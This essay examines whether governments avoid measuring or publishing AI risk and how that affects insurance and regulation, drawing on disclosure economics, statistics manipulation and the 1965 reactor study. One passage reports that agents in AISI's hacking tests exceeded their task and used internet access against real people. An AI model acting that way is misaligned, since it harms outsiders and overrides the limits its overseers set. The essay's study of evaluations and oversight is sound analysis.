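# Do governments avoid measuring AI risk, and what does that do to insurance and oversight?

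## What counts as measuring AI risk, and who uses the results

Risk measurement is any organised attempt to estimate how likely a harm is and how large it would be. AI harms range from a customer-service program that invents a refund policy to a model that helps criminals break into a power company. Companies, universities and insurers all measure some of these risks. Governments differ because they can require companies to report, they run their own test centres, and their figures have official authority. They also promote AI industries and buy and use AI systems, so they can have reasons to leave a risk unmeasured or withhold a measurement. Similar conflicts of interest have arisen over reactor accidents, inflation and air pollution, for which there is a longer record.

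### Three kinds of data

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, including dangerous things such as finding software flaws. Developers evaluate their own models, and outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research evaluate them too. The most relevant government centres here are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American CAISI (later CAISSI). AISI has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which founded it as the AI Safety Institute and last renamed it in autumn 2026. The two centres sometimes work together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers, among other things, how well a Chinese model turns a known software flaw into a working attack.

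AISI's hardest hacking test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, without human help and by routes the designers had not planted. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The news site Thesis9, in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), put the newest model's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also noted that the task was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched the model's safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of ability but much weaker evidence of risk, which also depends on who gets hold of the model, what they attack and what the damage costs.

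Evaluation figures go out of date quickly. AISI reports some of them as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace it grows almost sixfold in a year, so a government that withholds a result for twelve months would publish a figure about a sixth of the current one.

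Incident data are records of harms and near misses. The companies that build and deploy AI hold the most detailed records in their logs. Academic and non-profit groups collect incidents from across the industry, mostly from press reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for AI insurance by insurers and researchers, notes that these public collections rarely if ever give a cost in dollars. Insurers have their claims files, and governments receive whatever the law requires companies to report, though under the EU's AI Act much of that will reach only the authorities. Some failures are never recorded, because an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) can appear to work normally while it produces plausible wrong answers.

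One such record comes from AISI, a government tester. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and said it could resume most of its evaluations.

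A loss estimate puts an expected cost on a danger, usually in dollars per year. Insurers, catastrophe-modelling firms and research groups produce them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine, each for one type of attack, by multiplying four quantities:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

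An attacker has to get through every step of an attack, so the chance of success is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. In an invented example, a hundred gangs each make ten attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The total loss is $10 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the loss rises to $40 million.

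The difficult part is finding out how much AI changes each quantity. Murray and colleagues showed nine cybersecurity experts the test problems that models could solve and asked for estimates on one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms. For the other scenarios, language models playing the part of experts gave the estimates. Seven of the nine scenarios came out riskier with the AI of autumn 2025 than with no AI. But on the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the gap between human and simulated experts could exceed a factor of ten, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. For now, they offer a format for reporting risk. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives an example of the kind of finding they want: a model that scores above a certain mark on a benchmark implies, with 90 percent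 confidence, expected damage of more than $1 billion a year. An insurer or a regulator could use such a finding much more easily than a test score alone.

### From data to a premium

A premium is the price of an insurance policy. Werner and Modlin explain in a standard actuarial textbook that premiums should basically cover the insurer's expected losses and expenses on its policies, plus its target profit.

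Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in the coming year. The expected loss is $10,000 per firm. Staff, brokers and claims handling add, say, $3,000. Insurers also hold capital for bad years, and regulators typically want enough to survive a one-in-200-year loss. If the firms' losses are independent, a year that bad brings about 19 claims instead of the average ten, so the insurer needs roughly $9 million on top of its expected claims. If the investors who provide that capital want a 10 percent return, that adds $900,000 a year, or $900 per policy, and brings the premium to $13,900. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, included this charge for random variation in its 1988 pricing principles.

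All of this arithmetic depends on the 1 percent and the $1 million. For AI, Trout and colleagues would estimate the size of a typical loss from incident data, its probability from tests of the customer's own system, and the worst case from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. They rely on tests partly because claims are so scarce. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, bases its loss sizes on scenarios because no systematic claims history exists yet. Uncertainty about the probability and losses that strike many customers at once both raise the price further.

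An insurer facing a large risk can turn the customer away, charge extra or buy reinsurance, according to the actuarial paper *Risk Loads for Insurers*. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy from other insurers so that one bad year does not bankrupt them. An insurer can also write an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. When losses exceed what private money can cover, there may be a government backstop, a public promise to pay part of insured losses above a set level. American nuclear power has one. By Trout and colleagues' account, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs losses beyond that. They suggest that governments offering a similar promise for AI could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests, which no private tester could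 produce. Secret government figures would then directly affect what insurers charge.

Premiums then influence behaviour. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) describe owners of commercial buildings who replaced their roofs after their premiums rose, and they expect AI insurance to reward safer systems in the same way. Auditors, corporate buyers and investors need much the same information as insurers to certify systems, choose suppliers or decide where to invest.

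### What regulators do with the same figures

Regulators first need the data to decide the threshold at which a rule should apply. The common practice in AI, mostly in developers' own safety policies, is to require the developer to add safeguards if a model passes a certain test of dangerous ability. Murray and colleagues object that nobody has measured the risk in this process, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards reduced it enough. They propose that regulators set the limit as an amount of expected harm and then work out the corresponding test score. Nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to numerical risk assessment in a similar way.

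Incident data matter more for inspection. Repeated failures of a similar kind at one company are a reason to inspect its logs. In enforcement, test results and incident records serve as evidence that a company broke a condition or knew of a danger and did nothing.

A missing risk estimate probably hurts regulators more than insurers. An insurer can raise its premium to cover the uncertainty or decline to offer coverage, but a regulator that must justify an order to a court or legislature may be unable to act without an estimate.

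### Four ways to keep a risk out of view

Non-measurement means the government does not collect a figure it could have collected, as when a ministry buys an AI system for its benefits office and never checks its error rate. Withholding means collecting the figure but keeping it from the public, by classifying it as secret, delaying its release or simply not publishing it. Reclassification changes a definition or category so that a harm counts elsewhere or not at all, as when an AI agent deletes a hospital's records and officials log it as an ordinary software fault. Alteration changes the figure, or the method used to produce it, to get a preferred result, for instance by dropping the questions a model fails.

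These four practices leave different evidence. Altering a figure can leave two numbers that disagree, and outsiders may find the original. Reclassification leaves an old definition to compare with the new one. Withholding leaves a document and people who have read it. Non-measurement is the hardest to prove and also the easiest to allege, because it may leave no evidence at all.

Research on official statistics classifies these practices differently. *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022) examines how governments in Argentina, Brazil and Greece distorted economic figures, and distinguishes four ways of doing so. In outright manipulation, officials publish a number that their experts know to be wrong. In politically motivated guesstimating, nobody knows the true number, and officials choose a guess that favours the government. A government can also choose whichever legitimate method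 gives the most convenient result, or influence the statistic indirectly by changing the activity it measures. The study found outright manipulation rare, but three well-known scandals cannot show how common any of these practices is.

Georgiou's *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* defines manipulation more broadly. Type A is crude manipulation by changing results, ignoring agreed standards or suppressing finished statistics. Type B follows the letter of the rules, for instance by withholding funds from a survey so that it never produces an unwelcome number. In Type C, powerful actors shape the standard itself to serve their interests. For example, EU rules leave unpaid bills to suppliers out of government debt. Statisticians wanted to change that in 2013, but according to one press account Georgiou cites, national treasuries refused.

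| Term used here | Nearest types in Aragão and Linsi | Nearest types in Georgiou |
|---|---|---|
| Non-measurement | None | Preventing production of a statistic (B) |
| Withholding | None | Suppressing or delaying finished statistics (A); keeping source data from statisticians (B) |
| Reclassification | Convenient choice of method, where it turns on a definition | Stretching a standard (B); setting a biased one (C) |
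| Alteration | Outright manipulation; guesstimating; convenient choice of method | Changing results or ignoring standards (A); picking convenient sources (B) |

The table has no row for indirect means, such as a government paying its suppliers late so that less debt shows under the EU rule. The four terms don't cover this because statisticians still collect, compute and publish the debt figure correctly. Georgiou also includes attacks on the credibility of honest statistics, which the four terms don't cover either.

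The larger difference is that Aragão and Linsi focus on numbers that governments publish, in a field with manuals and independent experts whose own figures can be used for comparison. Even those figures can vary widely. They cite a calculation in which the value of foreign direct investment in unlisted Danish companies ranged from 22 to 156 percent of GDP, depending on which accepted method the statistician used. AI risk has fewer settled methods and few official series, so missing numbers are more likely than distorted ones, and the kinds of missing numbers need their own names. Billig and Marinho (2025), in *Manipulating Statistics and Statisticians*, raise the same possibility for China, where data that the state does not collect or publish may be as misleading as data that it does.

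Any of the four can work through control over the people who measure. Georgiou lists hiring, firing, threats and prosecution among the tools. Citing press reports, he describes a 2005 American case in which political supervisors told the head of the Bureau of Justice Statistics to cut findings about police treatment of black and Hispanic drivers from a news release. He refused. The Justice Department then put the report online without announcing it, and he lost his post and finished his career in a lower one. Billig and Marinho found persecution of statisticians in three of the four countries they studied, including both democracies, Greece and Argentina. Georgiou considers a statistics office permanently vulnerable if it sits inside a policy-making body. By that standard, CAISI is exposed, because it sits inside a department that also promotes American business. Georgiou adds that such a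 weakness can go unused for years, so its existence doesn't show that anyone has interfered.

### When a gap counts as evasion

A gap in the data is evasion only if the government could have measured or published the risk, it had a reason to prefer not to, and no other explanation, such as cost, security or technical difficulty, accounts for the gap equally well.

Motive is the weakest of these, because governments nearly always have some reason to dislike bad news. The case for avoidance depends mostly on testing the rival explanations. If an agency pleads cost, we can check whether it pays for comparable measurements elsewhere. We can also check whether the figures stopped only after they turned bad, and whether officials announced the gap or someone else discovered it. AISI's pause in its riskiest tests was a real gap in measurement, but the institute disclosed the incident behind it,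 gave a security reason and resumed most of the work within about two months. Security explains that gap better than reluctance does. Such a verdict can change over time. Georgiou uses intent to separate manipulation from error and lack of capacity, but he would reclassify an honest failing as manipulation once officials resist fixing it, especially if the failing suits them politically.

In an invented example, a welfare ministry uses an AI system to screen benefit claims and publishes a monthly count of wrongful refusals. The count triples, and six weeks before an election the minister stops publishing it, although the ministry's analysts keep counting. The minister is withholding the results. This is a clear case of evasion because the ministry could still publish the count, as it did the month before, at almost no cost and without exposing any secret, and the minister has an election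 to lose.

In a harder case, a government test centre finds that a new model from a domestic company can locate flaws in the software that runs power grids. The same government has just signed a large contract with that company, and the centre publishes nothing. It could have published, and the contract gives the government a motive not to, but a detailed report might also show attackers where to look. Security explains why the centre would withhold the method and the flaws. It explains less well why the centre would withhold the fact of the test or a coarse grade such as "high". If the centre publishes coarse grades for foreign models and none for this one, the security explanation is much weaker, and evasion is the better explanation unless the centre can point to a relevant difference between the models. If it publishes no grades for anyone, outsiders can say that it is withholding a result,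 but not yet why.

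## Why a government might not want to know, or not want others to know

A government without a risk estimate has trouble setting a threshold, justifying an inspection or planning for damage, so it needs a reason not to have one. The usual explanation is that it has other interests in AI. It promotes the technology, competes with other countries over it, depends on the investment it attracts and buys it for its own use. A high risk estimate quickly embarrasses the government in all of these roles. The benefits of measuring go to people who avoid a loss, mostly without knowing it, and may come under a different government.

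### The premises and their weak points

The easiest premise to document is that governments promote AI. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the American centre that tests AI belongs to a department that helps American firms sell their products. The US Atomic Energy Commission likewise promoted nuclear power while it licensed reactors. If officials warn about a product that ministers have just praised, the ministers look careless. But promoters also need the public's trust. A hospital may hesitate to buy an AI system until somebody independent has tested it, so a good official result would help the seller. This gives a government that promotes AI a reason to test systems and publish the good results, but no reason to publish the others unless buyers notice that they are missing.

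Officials who see AI as a contest with China may fear that publishing a weakness will slow their own firms or help China. But rivalry also gives them a reason to look for weaknesses, because an army that relies on a faulty system may lose. A competitive government therefore has good reason to test its own country's models and keep the results quiet, and to publish unflattering results about its rival's models.

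How much the American economy depends on AI investment is debatable. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Commerce Department's first estimate, up from 2.2 percent in the previous quarter. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported a 37.4 percent jump in investment in computers and related equipment. President Trump cited the growth figures and said the country was "doing unbelievably well". Other parts of the economy were weaker. *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that housing investment fell 3.3 percent and consumer spending stalled in September. *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited an estimate that AI could account for about a third of growth. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist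 Dean Baker called investment growth "almost entirely an AI story". He also attributed the rise in consumer spending largely to share prices, which would make a collapse in AI shares painful.

Much of the equipment comes from abroad, however, and national accountants subtract imports from GDP. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn calculated that AI-related investment and imports were about equal in the revised figures, so they roughly cancel out. Baker adds that AI projects take workers and materials away from other construction. The dependence may therefore be smaller than the headline figure suggests, although presidents still cite that figure. A bad test result also might not frighten investors. AISI's report that two OpenAI models could break into its simulated company network was alarming for security, but it also made the models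 look capable.

Governments also buy AI systems. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Officials who have chosen a system don't want to read that it fails. Yet a buyer benefits soon and directly from knowing about faults, because it can demand repairs or a lower price. Procurement therefore gives a ministry more reason to withhold test results than to avoid testing.

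The claim that voters don't reward prevention has better evidence, though it comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, even though, by the paper's estimate, a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 in later damage. In a newer study by Short and co-authors, however, people would give 48 percent to preparedness, far more than the country now spends, and majorities across the political spectrum favoured prevention (Georgia Tech, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, 2026). Both findings can be true, because someone who supports flood defences in a survey may not think on election day about a flood those defences prevented. Risk measurement is even harder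 to reward, since it prevents nothing until somebody acts on it.

### When measuring pays

A government that weighs these considerations will measure a risk if

p × B > c + q × L

Here p is the chance that the result changes a decision, B is what the government gains from the change, and c is the cost of the test. The chance that a bad result becomes public is q, and L is the political loss if it does. B, c and L need a common unit, such as the money ministers would give up to get the gain or avoid the loss.

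Suppose a health ministry is considering a $5 million test of whether AI agents can break into hospital networks. There is a 20 percent chance (p) that the test leads the ministry to change its security rules, and the ministry values that change at $200 million (B), so p × B is $40 million. The testers see a 30 percent chance of a bad result, which would harm ministers by the equivalent of $300 million if it became public. The chance that the test produces a bad result and the public learns of it (q) is 0.3 if the ministry has promised to publish whatever it finds, or 0.03 if it tests in secret and one secret in ten leaks.

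| Choice ($ million) | Expected gain, p × B | Cost, c | Expected political loss, q × L | Net value to the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret test | 40 | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| Public test | 40 | 5 | 90 | −55 |

The ministry's best option is a secret test, followed by no test, then a public test. It prefers a secret test to no test as long as the chance of a leak is below about 39 percent.

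Two of these assumptions are too simple. A leaked result probably does more damage than an announced one, because ministers have to explain the concealment as well as the danger. If L doubles for the secret test, its net value drops to $17 million, still the highest of the three options. Publication also lets hospitals act on the result. If that raises p to 0.5, the public test becomes worth $5 million to the ministry, which is better than no test but still worse than the secret test. L hardly matters to the public, because the loss falls mostly on the people in office.

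The inequality also shows that a government can fail to measure for innocent reasons. Skilled testers may be scarce, which makes c large, or p may be close to zero because no decision under consideration depends on the answer. A missing test is therefore not evidence that q × L is large until we have checked the other terms.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out a related result for companies. In their model a firm can pay to learn h, the expected harm from its product. If the law makes it disclose the finding, the information is worth

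E(π(h)) − π(E(h))

to the firm, where π is profit and E means the average. The first term is average profit when customers learn the true harm, and the second is profit when they assume average harm. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can keep a bad finding quiet and pass for one that never tested. Testing is then worth more to firms, and more of them do it. A duty to disclose thus gets more out of the information that exists and leaves less of it in existence, and either rule can turn out better for society.

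Ministers don't maximise profit, so the model applies to governments only by analogy. Still, a law that required a government to publish all its AI tests without specifying which tests to run could well lead it to run fewer. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this problem would disappear if regulators could also perfectly control the testing, but actual testing rules are narrow. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but don't have to test them for a heavier one. In the model, the disclosure rule makes no difference if firms must compensate customers for all harm, because customers no longer need to care about the risk and firms include it in their prices. A government that promises to pay part of AI losses through a backstop takes on some of that liability, which gives it a reason to find out how large the losses could be.

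### What outsiders can read into silence

Secrecy protects a government only if outsiders don't assume the worst. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under some conditions, outsiders should assume the worst.

Suppose a government has graded a model's danger from 1 (safe) to 10, with every grade equally likely beforehand. Everyone knows the test took place. The government can publish the grade or say nothing, but it can't lie, and it wants the model to look safe. If outsiders learned nothing from silence, they would assume the average grade, 5.5. A government with a grade from 1 to 5 would then publish, because its real grade is better than 5.5. Outsiders can work this out, so they take silence to mean a grade from 6 to 10, with an average of 8. Now a government with a 6 or 7 publishes too. The average of the remaining grades is 9, so a government with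 an 8 publishes, and then one with a 9, until only a government with a 10 has nothing to gain by publishing.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom's (2008) survey of the theory, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, introduces it with a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace is cheap to run. A buyer who knows the salesman has charts for all his furnaces should ask about the others.

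In practice, though, people do keep quiet. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) set out to explain why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. Shareholders may not know whether a manager has a forecast. The manager can prove there is one by showing it, but can't prove there isn't one. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unravelling fails for this reason across a whole family of models.

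Governments that never test make it easier for governments that do test to hide bad grades, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent government has a bad grade or no grade at all. With the same grades, if outsiders think there is an even chance that the government ran the test, it publishes grades 1 to 6 and hides 7 to 10. Outsiders then read silence as about 6.4, only slightly worse than the average of 5.5. If they are 90 percent sure that it tested, the government can hide only a 9 or a 10, and they read silence as about 8.1.

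Requiring governments to announce their tests would let everybody know that a result exists, but *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) gives a reason for caution. In its model, the party with the evidence chooses how to gather it, and the audience always does better when it can't watch the gathering. This is probably because a tester whose methods are visible can commit to a soft test and have people take the result at face value. Announcing a test would therefore help less than announcing it along with a demanding method that somebody else had chosen.

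An insurer can charge more when a government publishes no test result, because the government may be hiding a bad one. The insurer in the earlier example covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss. Suppose the 1 percent is an average: the insurer sees an 80 percent chance that the true figure is 0.5 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 3 percent. It expects the government to publish the lower figure and hide the higher one. If the insurer is certain that the government hasn't tested, its expected loss stays at $10,000 per firm. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the government has tested, silence raises the expected loss to about $13,300. The expected loss is about $22,900 at a 90 percent chance, and $30,000 if the insurer knows that the government has tested. If no test took place, customers pay more because the insurer wrongly suspects the government of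 hiding a bad result.

This reasoning assumes that the government would have published good news. If it classifies every result, an insurer learns nothing from its silence, so the insurer has to consider what the government has published before. Silence after a run of published reports, as when the American centre stopped issuing reports on models, deserves more weight than silence from an office that never published any, though a new secrecy rule or a budget cut might also explain it. Silence can suggest only that a risk is higher than average, not how an accident would happen or how large the largest claim might be, and an insurer needs to know both before it writes a policy.

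### Reasons to measure, and reasons to exaggerate

So far the example has assumed that the ministry faces no penalty for failing to test. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an AI attack shuts down hospitals, and that ministers who had never looked into the risk would then face extra blame they consider as bad as losing $1.1 billion. The expected blame is $55 million, just enough to make a public test as attractive as no test. Blame therefore changes the decision only if it is very large or disaster is fairly likely. It can also discourage testing, because a minister who ignored a warning is blamed more than one who never received it. Fear of blame is most effective at encouraging tests when a government expects to act on the results.

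Governments also need true figures for their own decisions. *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014), a study of Chinese statistics, describes how local officials exaggerated grain harvests during the Great Leap Forward to please their superiors. The central government believed them and took its normal percentage of the reported harvest, which left farmers with nothing to eat. Together with other policies, this caused a famine that killed about 30 million people. Security agencies need accurate information about AI because they can't defend a network without knowing what an attacker's model can do. Secret tests meet that need, so the agencies' influence probably makes governments less likely to avoid measuring AI risk and more likely to withhold the results.

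Elections give politicians reasons both to seek bad figures and to hide them. An opposition party gains from a bad figure, so it has reason to ask for one, and a new government can publish it and blame the last. Wallace suggests that new leaders of Chinese provinces might similarly report low growth at first in order to show improvement later. A government that has been in office for years can't blame anyone else, and it has the most to lose just before a vote.

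Some officials gain when a danger looks large. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the air force, which wanted money for its own missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 long-range missile launchers, and the United States was ahead. Governments can also gain by looking poor, and Wallace cites research on some that under-report their wealth to qualify for cheap loans.

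An agency that wants a bigger AI budget, or a ministry that wants tighter export controls, has a similar motive to exaggerate what AI can do or how far a rival has advanced. In its 2025 plan, the White House told the American centre to evaluate Chinese models for how closely they follow the Communist Party's line, and to publish the results where appropriate. This is reasonable to measure, and the instruction is not evidence that anyone inflated a result, but readers of such a report should check whether the testers ran comparable tests on domestic models. AISI's figures are easier to trust on this point because it has published hacking results for American models as well as for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

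### Which governments misreport

Wallace argues that governments avoid falsifying statistics mainly because of the expected harm to them from exposure. That depends on how likely exposure is and how much it would hurt, which is close to q × L applied to altering figures. A free press and an opposition make exposure more likely, so altered figures should be more common in autocracies.

The best-known test of this idea compares official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night. Places grow brighter as their economies expand, and governments can't easily fake the light. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared democracies and autocracies by how much reported GDP rises for a given increase in light. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and used Freedom House's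 ratings of political freedom. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies, and Martinez concluded that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent.

The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many of the ways autocracies' economies may differ, such as having more factories or fewer street lights. It also varied in ways that economic structure doesn't readily explain. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), it was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy, in *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), that the exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which no outsider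 can verify. Autocracies avoided inflating trade figures, which their trading partners also record.

Wallace made a similar comparison inside one country. He subtracted growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth in 30 Chinese provinces from 2000 to 2009, on the theory that officials watch GDP closely and electricity much less. In years when a province changed its governor or party secretary, reported GDP growth exceeded electricity growth by about one percentage point more than in other years, after he allowed for industrial growth and other real causes. Quarterly data put the difference at between 1 and just over 1.5 points. The evidence is only suggestive, because three of his four annual estimates were significant only at the 10 percent level, a loose standard. Wallace acknowledges that electricity figures can be wrong too, since China under-reported its coal use around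 2000.

COVID-19 allowed researchers to compare official death counts with excess deaths, the number above what past trends predict. An analysis of up to 197 countries divided estimated excess deaths by reported COVID-19 deaths to the end of 2021. A country that scored 0.1 higher on a democracy index running from 0 to 1 had a ratio about 5.8 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 9.5 percent). Daily counts from less democratic countries were also suspiciously smooth. But lack of capacity was an important factor too. Differences in health systems accounted for 31 percent of the explained variation, compared with 12 percent for democracy. For countries without complete death registers, the excess deaths are estimates from a statistical model. The results support the idea that autocracies hide deaths, but much of the gap had other causes.

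Democracies misreport too. Chan and co-authors used night lights to study only democracies and found that exaggerated growth figures tended to come before a rise in the government's popularity. An overstatement of about 1 percent went with a 0.5 percent increase in the share of voters who intended to support the government. Politicians also pressure statisticians openly. Howard, in *Government Statistical Agencies and the Politics of Credibility*, recounts a 1995 phone call in which Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the US House, threatened to remove the Bureau of Labor Statistics' entire budget unless it "fixed" the inflation rate. He wanted a lower figure because it would slow the growth of Social Security payments.

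Howard's Canadian example involves non-measurement. In 2010 the government moved most questions from the compulsory census to a voluntary survey and blamed public complaints about intrusive questions. When nobody could substantiate the complaints, it claimed that senior statisticians had recommended the change. The chief statistician threatened to resign unless ministers withdrew that claim. Opposition parties, provinces, businesses and academics could protest because the questions already existed and they had been using the answers. An AI test that a ministry never commissioned has no such users. The press and the opposition can catch a false figure by comparing it with another source, but they have much less to check when there is no figure. Democracy is therefore probably a better safeguard against altering AI results than against failing to collect them.

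The cross-country studies also concern figures that most governments publish every year. Few governments test AI models at all, so the 35 percent figure can't be applied to AI. Martinez's breakdown of where the exaggeration occurs is more useful. Outside groups can test any AI model that is on sale, and insurers have their own claims files, so a government that misreported those risks would have a fair chance of being caught. Outsiders can't check an unreleased model, a classified test or the error rate of a system inside a ministry. If AI follows the pattern of the growth figures, government results in these areas deserve the most suspicion, in democracies as well as autocracies.

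## The reactor accident study that the US Atomic Energy Commission did not publish

In 1965 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a draft estimate of the damage a large reactor accident could cause. It kept the estimate from the public and sent Congress a two-page letter without a damage figure, while Congress was deciding whether to extend federal insurance for reactors. We know a lot about the decision because the agency's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, later employed historians and opened its files to them.

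The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had made the AEC both promoter and regulator of nuclear power. In 1956 Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked whether a separate agency should regulate the industry. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, replied that such a young industry needed a single administration. The Joint Committee oversaw the AEC, but it also wanted the industry to grow.

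### The 1957 study and the $560 million limit

In 1954 Francis McCune, a General Electric manager, warned Congress that a reactor accident could cost more than any contractor or insurance company was worth. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reports that by 1956 American insurers had formed three pools that together offered $60 million to $65 million of cover per plant. No other industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. The nuclear companies still wanted more cover. Consolidated Edison said it would build its reactor but wouldn't put fuel in it, and General Electric threatened to stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois.

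The AEC wanted the government to cover the remaining losses without limit, because nobody could justify a specific limit. Anderson, a former insurance executive, thought Congress would reject unlimited coverage. The Joint Committee's staff director, James Ramey, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. AEC officials objected that the number had "no sound basis" but accepted it to get a law passed.

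Anderson also asked for a detailed estimate of the damage. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which universities ran for the AEC, delivered one, WASH-740, in March 1957. It covered a hypothetical reactor that produced 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity about thirty miles from a large city. In the worst of its three cases, half of the reactor's radioactive products escaped into the air. Depending mainly on the weather, the release would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause between $500,000 and about $7 billion of property damage.

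They had much less evidence for the probability of an accident. Some experts refused to give a number. Others put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, and the study warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". It then used the most pessimistic figure in an example. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have one such accident in a thousand years. If each accident killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year. Each American's annual chance of dying this way would be about one in 50 million, compared with about one in 5,000 for dying in a car accident.

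The AEC gave the study to Congress and used it to argue for federal insurance. The Price-Anderson Act became law that September. It required the operator of a large reactor to buy the private insurance available, about $60 million, and promised up to $500 million more from the government. Nobody was liable for damage above $560 million, so the victims of a larger accident would have had to ask Congress for help. In a $7 billion accident, the Act would have covered 8 percent of the damage.

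Chet Holifield, a California congressman, was the only dissenter on the Joint Committee. He argued that Congress was gambling with people's lives if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the full risk. Anderson won a requirement in the Act that the AEC publish the reports of its reactor safety advisers, which it had tried to keep internal.

### A larger reactor and a worse result

The Act applied only to reactors licensed before August 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before requesting an extension of the Act. Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, said yes. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes what followed.

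The AEC again hired Brookhaven and set up a steering committee under Clifford Beck, its senior technical regulator. At its first meeting, in August 1964, the committee agreed that the report should be as objective as possible. Members also wanted to avoid pessimism that would make the public less willing to accept nuclear power, and optimism that would look like a whitewash. Some expected milder results than in 1957, because engineers had learned more about reactors and added safety systems.

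But reactors had also grown. Brookhaven now assumed a reactor that produced 1,000 megawatts, at least five times as much as in 1957, and therefore contained more radioactive material. It also assumed that the safety systems failed and that the building around the reactor had a large hole. An early calculation gave 45,000 deaths. The scientists soon dropped casualty figures because they considered them too uncertain and sure to provoke an emotional reaction. In December their leader, Kenneth Downes, told the steering committee that an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. Brookhaven's experts expected the worst case to be 40 to 100 times worse than in 1957, although their eventual estimate of the damage, $17 billion, was only about two and a half times the 1957 figure.

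Beck hoped that a low probability would make these results less alarming. He hired a consulting firm, the Planning Research Corporation, which had records covering 1,500 reactor-years, meaning the years of operation of all the reactors added together. It was 95 percent confident that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor per year. The number is easy to reproduce. If the chance were exactly one in 500, the probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be

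(1 − 1/500)^1500 ≈ 0.05

A higher chance would make a clean record even less likely. The firm believed the true chance was below one in 500, but it couldn't show this from the data. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 by the same method would take about 300,000 clean reactor-years, or 3,000 years with a hundred reactors.

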